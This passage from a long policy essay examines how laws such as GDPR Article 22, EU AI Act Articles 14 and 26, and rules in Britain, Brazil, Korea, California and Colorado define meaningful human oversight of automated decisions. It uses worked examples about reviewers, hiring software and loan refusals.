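Reviewers catch three quarters of the errors in Office A and 6 percent in Office B. An auditor who sees only the override rate cannot tell the offices apart without knowing how many errors there were to catch. For this reason, the European Data Protection Supervisor is wary of a Spanish police system in which officers accepted the risk rating in 95 percent of cases.

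An auditor could tell the offices apart by giving independent experts a random sample of the refusals that reviewers approved, without showing them the software's proposals. In a sample of 300, the experts should find about one wrong refusal in Office A and about 28 in Office B. The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 percent, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also warns that sampling comes too late for the people affected and may miss errors in cases outside the sample.

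Another method is for the organisation to plant misleading data or false results in the reviewers' work and check whether they object. The Dutch authority compares this to mystery shopping. If the organisation planted 100 wrong refusals, reviewers in Office A should catch about 75 and those in Office B about 6. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, which project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they missed one.

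Planted errors test a reviewer's attention better than their judgement, because whoever plants an error has to know the right answer. That is possible with a gun added to an X-ray image of a suitcase, or with a misplaced comma or another customer's payslip in a loan application. But sensible loan officers would disagree about many applicants, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A reviewer could therefore catch every planted error and still defer to the software whenever a case was difficult.

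An organisation can measure how much its reviewers defer to software by having them decide some cases before they see the software's result. If they then often change a sound decision to match a wrong result, they trust the software too much. Reviewing cases this way takes longer, so an office whose reviewers have 25 seconds a case could do it only for a small sample.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the reviewers may be careful or arbitrary, or the software may be bad. The EDPS warns institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent correction to work properly. It also lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, but relying on it alone is risky because reviewers who know that managers expect overrides can override decisions just to meet that expectation. The rate at which reviewers detect known errors is harder to fake. However, the Dutch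 authority fears that close monitoring could make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly.

### Cases that no reviewer sees

Planted errors and samples of reviewed cases show how well people handle the cases that reach them, but in many organisations software determines which cases those are. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

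That defence is accurate in that an official decided every application, but allocation can change outcomes even if every official is careful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two districts each have 5,000 benefit claimants and that 5 percent of claims in each contain a mistake. Software sends inspectors to 400 claimants in the first district and 100 in the second, picking no better than chance within each. The inspectors find 20 mistakes in the first district and 5 in the second. All 25 decisions are correct and made by a person, yet claimants in the first district are four times as likely to face a penalty.

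*Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, argues that Article 22 is difficult to apply when a decision has several stages, some automated and some not. One complication is that an organisation may involve people properly in general and still leave some individuals entirely to the machine. If an employer's software rejects 9,500 of 10,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 500 applications, a person has chosen everyone the employer hires, but the decision to reject the 9,500 was solely automated.

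It can also be hard to say where the decision is made. If the software ranks the 10,000 and the recruiter reads from the top until the vacancies are full, the software has rejected nobody, but the applicant in 6,000th place is no better off than if it had. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic processes. The SCHUFA judgment later allowed an early score to be treated as the decision, but only if another organisation draws strongly on it.

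The Dutch data protection authority takes a permissive view of automated selection of people for checks. In October 2024 it considered that public bodies may make automated risk selections without a specific law if a person then assesses each case with meaningful intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The bodies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. The government repeated this position in a written answer to the lower house in July 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

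The advice depends on the idea that selection alone has little effect on a person. This is doubtful for some checks, and the same authority acknowledged in its consultation draft that asking people for further information can affect them significantly. The condition about discrimination is essential, because an inspector who sees only the selected claimants cannot tell that the software has passed over similar people elsewhere.

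The draft also offers a partial remedy: mixing randomly chosen people into the cases that reviewers receive. The authority proposed this to stop reviewers from trusting the software blindly, but it would also show whether the selection works. In the example of the two districts, inspectors would find mistakes in about 5 percent of both the random and the selected cases, and the office would learn that its software was no better than random selection. The drawback is that some people are checked for no particular reason.

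### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to companies and officials using the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, a practice they compare to greenwashing. They trace the loop to remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A person who can change those instructions is in a loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that systems that make decisions about people usually have no such return path, so the phrase conceals whether the person controls the result or only receives information about it.

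They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put much the same questions to Uber. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies, similarly warns in a comment on the EDPS checklist that a company's documents may describe a person as "in the loop" when that person has little time, information or authority in practice, so that review becomes "an evidentiary label".

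Wilson and colleagues also cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who raised problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with meaningful human control of weapons. They see the same problems in health care, finance and aviation.

Their objection to the metaphor is less convincing than their objection to its use. Some decision systems do have a return path, for example when an office corrects its software after reviewers or applicants report errors, as the EDPS recommends. Better vocabulary would not remove the incentive for humanwashing, because a company without a valid exception to Article 22 would still benefit from exaggerating what its reviewers do.

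## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only when software decides about someone and no person takes a meaningful part. Article 14 binds the company that builds the system, and Article 26 binds the organisation that uses it. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed Articles 14 and 26 until December 2027 for most uses, so there are no judgments or fines under them yet. The only sources on what they require are the text, some draft guidance and early commentary.

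Both articles cover high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or rights, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Only specific uses within each area count. High-risk systems also include AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. Under the Act, a system's provider is the body that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system.

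### A duty to design for oversight

*Article 14*, as it stood in the European Commission's online copy in late July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

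Under the article, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

Hiring software shows how this might work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with staff of an Italian bank, describes a typical system in five stages. The software parses CVs and job descriptions to extract facts, then converts those facts into lists of numbers. It scores applicants by how closely their numbers match those of the job, and ranks them to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

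Suppose a logistics company buys such a system to hire 20 warehouse supervisors. It receives 2,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the 100 that the software ranks highest. One applicant, Elif, has run a night shift for six years, but her CV is in two columns, so the parser jumbles her job titles and the software ranks her 1,400th.

The Act does not prescribe particular measures for such a system, but the two companies might divide the work like this:

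| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider might do | What the employer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Test the parser on many layouts and disclose that it often misreads two-column CVs | Teach the recruiter to look for jumbled CVs |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Show the recruiter the CV before the score | Have the recruiter judge some CVs without a score |
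| Interpret the output | Explain that a score of 72 measures similarity to the job description, not a 72 percent chance of doing the job well | Check that the recruiter understands this |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Let the recruiter open any application and move it up | Give the recruiter permission and time to do so |
| Stop the system | Provide a way to halt the ranking without losing applications | Decide who may halt it and how staff will sort applications meanwhile |

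### What the employer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties as a deployer of the system. The employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

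According to *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, providers supply the tools for oversight and deployers assign the people. This is sensible, because only the provider can redesign the screen and only the employer can give the recruiter enough time. But oversight can fail even if both seem to have done their part. Suppose the recruiter has the training, authority and time to look beyond the top 100 but never does. The provider has built what Article 14 requires, and it is hard to say which duty the employer has broken. The most likely is the duty to follow the provider's instructions. If those tell employers to check a sample of low-ranked CVs, an employer that skips the sample is in breach. Article 14 requires the provider to identify suitable measures for the deployer, but a company that sells its software as a way to save time has little reason to make those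 measures demanding.

The provider may also know less about its own product than the table implies. Many hiring tools now run on a general-purpose language model from another company. The tool's provider is responsible for compliance even if the model's developer keeps the technical details secret. Punzi and colleagues warn that without these details, the deployer may struggle to oversee the system. For example, the recruiter won't learn why the model gave Elif a low score if the provider can't find out.

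An employer can become a provider by accident. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this may happen when someone changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants might therefore have to meet all of a provider's obligations, including tests it has no means of carrying out.

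### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain how Article 14 differs from Article 22 by distinguishing two kinds of human involvement. Involvement is constitutive, which they compare to a gate, if the system cannot produce a decision without the person. It is corrective, which they compare to a switch, if the system decides by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result.

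The distinction restores the meanings that "in the loop" and "on the loop" usually have in the weapons debate. The EU's expert group had blurred those meanings in 2019. Baum and Laux also criticise scales of automation that treat the change from needing a person's approval to letting a person veto as just one more step. They argue that this changes the kind of role the person has. On Noel Sharkey's scale for weapons, the change falls between levels 3 and 4.

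On its wording, Article 22 leaves a decision alone if a person acted as a gate. Article 14 requires a switch, meaning somebody who is prepared and able to step in. Baum and Laux argue that good corrective oversight may protect people better than a gatekeeper who approves everything. The logistics company could handle its 1,900 low-ranked applicants in several ways, and the two laws treat them differently:

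| How the company rejects applicants | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects them and nobody can intervene | Solely automated, so the company needs an exception | Not allowed |
| Software rejects them, but a trained recruiter checks samples and can reverse any rejection | Still solely automated | Can comply |
| A recruiter approves every rejection without reading the application | Solely automated, as regulators read the article | The software can comply; the employer's position depends on the recruiter's training, authority and support, and on the provider's instructions |
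| A recruiter reads every application and decides | Does not apply | Still apply |

Checking samples can be effective. Suppose the parser jumbles 120 of the 2,000 CVs and nearly all of these end up outside the top 100. In a random sample of 100 rejected applications, the recruiter should find about six jumbled ones, enough to notice the fault, search for other two-column CVs and have them scored again. At three minutes per application, checking the sample takes five hours, while reading all 1,900 would take 95.

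Whether this helps Elif depends on timing. If the rejections go out immediately and the recruiter reviews a sample once a month, only later applicants benefit. If the company holds the rejections until the recruiter has finished, the recruiter may read Elif's application properly. Baum and Laux treat these as different modes of oversight because only a person who can act before an output takes effect can change that decision. Article 14 does not say which mode it requires. Since the overseer must be able to override or reverse individual outputs, a monthly audit that only adjusts the software is probably not enough. But the article seems to allow the overseer to reverse Elif's rejection after she has received it.

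Articles 14 and 22 differ less in practice than in their wording, because regulators and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal already refuse to count rubber-stamping as human involvement. Baum and Laux's comparison also omits an advantage of Article 22, which gives applicants rights, including human review of many automatic rejections. Article 14 gives Elif no right to demand that the overseer open her application.

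The AI Act and the GDPR apply side by side, so a company that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act may still be in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask the deployer to explain the part that a listed high-risk system played in a significant decision that harms them, even if a person made the decision. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who read the file but trusted the system's score too much could get an explanation under Article 86 but not under Article 22.

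In many offices the gatekeeper and the overseer will be the same person. The drafters evidently expected this, because Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. Baum and Laux see a conflict between the roles, since a recruiter who must approve each shortlist is part of the process that needs overseeing. They suggest having someone else check the overall pattern of results, or having the software flag when the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. Either precaution would be sensible for the logistics company, but Article 14 does not expressly require them.

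### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in one case, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. The gain is probably smaller because the reviewers compare the same two pictures, so a lookalike who fools one may well fool the other. The word "separately" suggests that the second reviewer should do more than approve the first reviewer's answer.

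There is a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can get somebody arrested or turned away at a border. The check is guaranteed only in other settings, such as a stadium looking for banned fans, if data protection law allows the stadium to do this.

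Article 26 provides different safeguards when police search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the system. This rule resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and raises the same question of how much an officer has to do before a decision no longer rests solely on the match.

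The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches resembles the two-person rule that armed forces have long had for nuclear weapons, under which nobody can handle or launch one alone. The resemblance is poor evidence that the drafters borrowed from the military, because the Act does not refer to the nuclear rule and the two rules have different purposes. The nuclear rule mainly guards against an unauthorised act by one person. The biometric check guards against mistaken identification, and the recital that explains it refers to the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

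### What "effective" leaves open

Like the military requirement, Article 14 has the weakness of leaving its standard undefined. Oversight has to be "effective", but the drafters did not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, how many cases one person may handle or how quickly they must be able to step in. Measures need only be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers have to build them in only when this is technically feasible, and have to enable people to oversee the system only "as appropriate and proportionate". Baum and Laux consider a threshold hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and because the result of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting together.

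Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability for oversight, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned somebody and trained them. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, concludes that evidence of the capability will have to come from contracts, because a provider who promises to pay for failures has a reason to prevent them. This underestimates what regulators can observe, since they could plant errors and count how many the overseer finds, as the Dutch data protection authority proposed for reviews under Article 22 of the GDPR. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act obliges anyone to run such a test. The provider of a hiring tool also checks its own compliance before selling it. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body.

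The wording on automation bias is weaker still. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, but a person can be aware of it and still give in. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual are enough, even if recruiters keep accepting every score. Lawmakers had a fair reason not to demand more, since a provider cannot control what another company's staff think. But they could have required providers to show, in tests with typical users, that people catch a reasonable share of the system's mistakes.

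*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice when they fail. If this is right, Article 14 becomes harder to satisfy as systems improve. But fewer mistakes also mean fewer people harmed, so a very accurate system with an inattentive overseer may still be safer than an inaccurate one with an alert overseer. Article 14 does not make clear whether weak oversight is acceptable when a system is highly accurate.

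In July 2026 lawmakers also relaxed a broader duty to train staff. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to help employees develop this understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. The recruiter at the logistics company must therefore have the necessary training, but a warehouse manager who picks from the shortlist may know very little about how the software made it.

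### The case for a flexible standard

The best argument for the vague wording is that Article 14 has to cover very different systems. The Act's list includes software that ranks emergency calls and software that helps officials examine asylum applications. A rule that a person must spend ten minutes on each case would delay ambulances and still be too short for most asylum files. Organisations might also meet a fixed minimum without reviewing cases any better, for example by leaving each file open on screen for ten minutes. Even the critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that a law for so many fields will be open to interpretation.

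American officials defend "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons in much the same way. The civilian version is easier to defend because outsiders can enforce it, which no court or inspectorate does for the Pentagon's formula. Authorities can demand a provider's documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what "effective" means. Courts have already given "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR a more definite meaning, although the ruling against Uber came almost five years after the regulation took effect.

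Until there are rulings, the defence depends on others to fill in the details, and they are behind schedule. Technical standards are supposed to supply most of those details. If the EU adopts a standard on human oversight, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as a reason for postponing the rules, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also tells the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time.

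The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 do not fill the gap either. They are not binding, and they cover only which systems are high-risk, leaving the requirements themselves, including oversight, to later guidelines. The Commission was originally due to publish final guidelines on classification by February 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new deadline as 1 August 2027, four months before the rules start to apply. It also reports that, about a year after countries were supposed to appoint their authorities, only a few, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a contact point for enforcement. A provider designing a hiring tool today therefore has to guess what oversight an inspector will consider effective, and in many countries does not yet know which authority will carry out the inspection.

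### Tools outside the rules

A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk really consider each case, but the AI Act largely prevents companies from avoiding its rules this way. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that whether a system belongs on the list of high-risk uses depends only on its intended purpose, and that a provider cannot obtain an exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Software that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision.

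The Act has its own exemption, however. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the matter, or perform a preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment itself, and must document its reasons and register the system. Authorities can ask for the documents. In July 2026 lawmakers reduced the information that providers must register but kept the duties to document and register.

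A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Scoring a job applicant is profiling, and so is sorting visa applicants by risk, as the British Home Office did with a tool that it said merely allocated applications. An AI tool of that kind in an EU country would be high-risk even if an official decided every case.

The Commission also wants to stop providers from splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Its draft guidelines treat several components that together influence a decision as one system. The parser that jumbled Elif's CV could be exempt only if it were a separate product, not part of a system that scores applicants.

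An exempt system can harm Elif too. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes one such system, a tool that organises information in CVs to help recruiters search them. If the logistics company uses such a tool and it loses the title "shift manager" from Elif's CV, she will not appear when the recruiter searches for that title. She is then no better off than if she had ranked 1,400th, but nobody had to design this tool for oversight or train anyone to watch for its mistakes. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) advises companies that the exemptions are narrow, but this one covers a task that can determine whose application a person sees.

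The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone without a forklift licence, is generally not an AI system under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it, because the GDPR covers automated decisions whatever the technology.

### Military systems

The Act's widest exclusion is in the military field, where the demand for human control was loudest. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not require an override function, a trained overseer or a second reviewer for a targeting database like Lavender, though it requires the first two for a tool that ranks warehouse supervisors.

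Lawmakers excluded military and national security systems from the AI Act because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, not because they thought these systems less dangerous. The preamble adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is less reassuring than it could be, because states have not added binding rules on autonomous weapons to the general laws of war.

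The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same face recognition software to an army and a police force, it must comply with the Act when selling to the police. Article 14 could indirectly improve some military products, because a manufacturer may prefer to build one version with proper controls. An army that buys the software may still switch the controls off.

### When the rules take effect

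Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk systems until standards and other support were available. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The result was Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The regulation belongs to the same package as the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, which lawmakers have not yet agreed on.

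The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, also by August 2028.

Many older systems will not have to comply even then. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the Act's cut-off date unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified in a recital that only one unit of the same type and model needs to have been on the market before that date. Providers therefore have a reason to avoid significant design changes, since they could go on selling an old hiring tool to new customers for years without having to add an override function. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case,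 but private employers have no such deadline.

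## Versions in other countries and in sector laws

Britain kept the GDPR's limits on automated decisions when it left the EU, but later rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, British organisations may generally leave significant decisions to software if they provide safeguards. Brazil entitles people to a review of automated decisions but no longer guarantees that a human carries it out. In California, only a doctor or another competent health professional may decide for an insurer that a treatment is medically unnecessary.

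Marta, the plumber who missed two loan payments while in hospital, would have different rights in each of these places. The main difference is whether a person has to take part in every decision, only in serious ones, or afterwards if she asks.

### Permission with safeguards

If a British bank uses software to refuse Marta, it no longer has to show that the contract made automation necessary or that she consented. It must tell her about the decision, let her put her case and contest the result, and arrange human intervention if she asks. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. If the software used Marta's hospital records, the bank would need either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that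 justified the decision.

Parliament also wrote into the Act that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU regulators had put this idea only in guidance. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, sets criteria similar to those of the EU's regulators but is firmer on a few points. A person has to take part in every decision, so if a clerk checks one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. The person must also act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as taking part.

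These criteria deal with nominal approval fairly well, but they are still a draft, and the government can override them. The Act lets ministers declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of review does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to define the standard quickly, or to let an overloaded benefits office count 20-second approvals as meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

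The British rules remove one reason for banks to pretend that a human decided. An EU bank without a valid exception needs a clerk to take part in the decision, or appear to, before it can refuse Marta's application. A British bank can admit that software decided. It could still avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by involving a clerk, but they are a small burden if few applicants use them. The drawback for Marta is that a human considers her case only if she asks.

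Marta may not get even that if the bank uses a simple rule. The ICO considers that software makes no decision of its own when it merely applies a rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A bank might say the same of a rule that refuses everyone with two missed payments. The comparison is weak, because the bank's rule judges how Marta behaved, but the draft leaves some room for it. Software could therefore fall outside the law's scope because it is simple, even though a crude rule may harm Marta more than a good scoring system would.

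*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended law enforcement provisions of the Data Protection Act, applies the same test of meaningful involvement to police decisions with adverse effects. The police may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as they reasonably can. This exception is sensible because people normally have to ask for a review, and a suspect who doesn't know about a decision cannot do so.

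### Review or explanation on request

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a "natural person" review decisions made solely by software. The government removed those words before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would hamper start-ups and the supply of credit, and the veto stood.

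Brazilians can still demand a review of an automated decision, but a bank may let software do the review. If the bank refused a customer because of someone else's missed payments, the software may reach a different result once it has the right data. Marta's data are correct because she did miss payments while she was in hospital, so the software will refuse her again unless somebody has designed it to take account of hospital stays. In December 2024, the Senate passed an AI bill with a right to human review for high-risk systems and sent it to the lower house.

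Quebec law keeps a role for a person in automated decisions. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated means has had to tell the individual so, at the latest when it announces the decision. If asked, it must also give the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The individual can present observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision". These duties apply even if the decision has no significant effects, so a shop that automatically refuses a refund has the same duties as a bank. But the law does not require the staff member to have any particular training, and it is vague about what they must do after hearing the observations.

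Since March 2024, people in South Korea have had the right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. If someone refuses, the organisation must normally drop the decision or have a person make it again. The right does not apply if the decision is based on consent, a legal provision or the needs of a contract. These exceptions cover many loan applications, so Marta might have only a right to an explanation.

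A 2021 Korean law on public administration lets public offices fully automate an official decision if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. The French commission of 1975 drew a similar line when it accepted automatic payroll but not automatic judgement of people. Discretion may be a better test than whether a decision is "solely" automated, because it reserves human time for cases that require judgement. Somebody still has to determine which decisions involve discretion.

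China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, appears to give people broader rights than Korea's. When an automated decision has a major effect on them, people can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone. The provision has no exception for contracts or consent. It also sets no requirements for the person who takes over, so a company could give Marta's file to an employee who knows nothing about lending.

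Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, opened for signature in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is a right to be heard, but the treaty does not expressly require a human to consider those views. National law can authorise automated decisions if it also provides safeguards.

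Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, Convention 108+ does not exclude defence and national security altogether. Governments may make exceptions for both, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. If the convention took effect, it would be one of the few civilian rules on automated decisions to cover military files. It needs 38 ratifications to take effect without the agreement of every party to the older convention, and in early 2025 it was still a few short.

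Like Article 22, all these laws may let an organisation avoid their requirements by adding a clerk to the decision process. Brazil's approach does not require a human reviewer, so no reviewer need be blamed for a decision they don't control, but it offers little to people who want a person to reconsider a refusal.

### Human involvement as a way out

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which apply from 1 January 2027, cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business is outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

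If Marta's clerk in Los Angeles meets these conditions, these rules don't require the bank to give her notice, an explanation or an alternative. Otherwise it must tell her in advance how the software works and let her opt out. It can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has authority to overturn the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency narrowed it in 2025 after businesses objected.

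The three conditions address nominal approval, since a clerk who never opens the file fails them. But a clerk can meet all three and still trust the score too much, so they do little to prevent deference.

The rules can also give lenders an incentive to use token reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and 2 percent of applicants appeal. At half an hour each, the appeals take 100 hours. Having a clerk spend five minutes on every application would take 833 hours, so complying with the rules takes less time than avoiding them through a real review. A 30-second review of every application would take only 83 hours. It would probably not meet the conditions, but an outsider would find that hard to prove.

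The privacy regulations also exclude many businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company is covered only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Employers that use a tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

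### An appeal to a person

Colorado's new rules can apply even if a person makes the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" decisions in fields such as lending, housing and employment. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. If a clerk in Denver reads Marta's file carefully and follows the score because the software is usually right, Article 22 would give her no rights. The Colorado law would still require the bank to tell her what the software did and offer her a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

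The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and be able to understand the software's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". This is stronger than the AI Act's wording, which only calls for people to remain aware of automation bias. A breach will be hard to prove, because a reviewer who often agrees with the software isn't necessarily deferring to it.

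Companies have to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the right to it is weaker than the definition suggests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the law on 14 May to replace an earlier AI act that never took effect. The earlier act would have required human review on appeal where technically feasible. That requirement would have been harder to avoid, because a company can usually have a person read a file but can much more easily dispute whether doing so is worth the expense.

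The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to prove that a review is unreasonable. It presumes that review is reasonable if someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of whoever made the first decision, and automated decision tools could not assist. The company would have to protect reviewers from retaliation, answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to the evidence.

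One of the draft's examples undermines this. A shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was too low. The reviewer may stop there without examining the underlying evidence. That seems inconsistent with the statute, which requires reviewers to consider relevant primary evidence. At Marta's bank, a reviewer could likewise confirm that the software had correctly counted two missed payments without asking why she missed them.

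The department revised the draft in October and added a presumption that the software's output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to the presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argues that it confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

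The presumption is reasonable, even though the objection to it is logically correct. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and the company has the records. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put Uber in much the same position. A company that cannot rebut the presumption mainly has to inform people and offer a review where that is reasonable.

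Crenshaw also says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits the requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence, have access to information about the output and not default to that output. Those requirements make the definition stronger than most.

The October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, also lets companies rebut the presumption by pointing to consistently applied hard cut-offs. So, as in Britain, a bank with a crude rule on missed payments might have fewer duties than one with a sophisticated score.

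The exemptions are broad. Many health organisations are exempt from the main duties, and insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules count as compliant. Fraud prevention does not count as a consequential decision, and the employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Both limits would probably exclude an Uber driver in Denver who works as an independent contractor and loses an account over alleged fraud.

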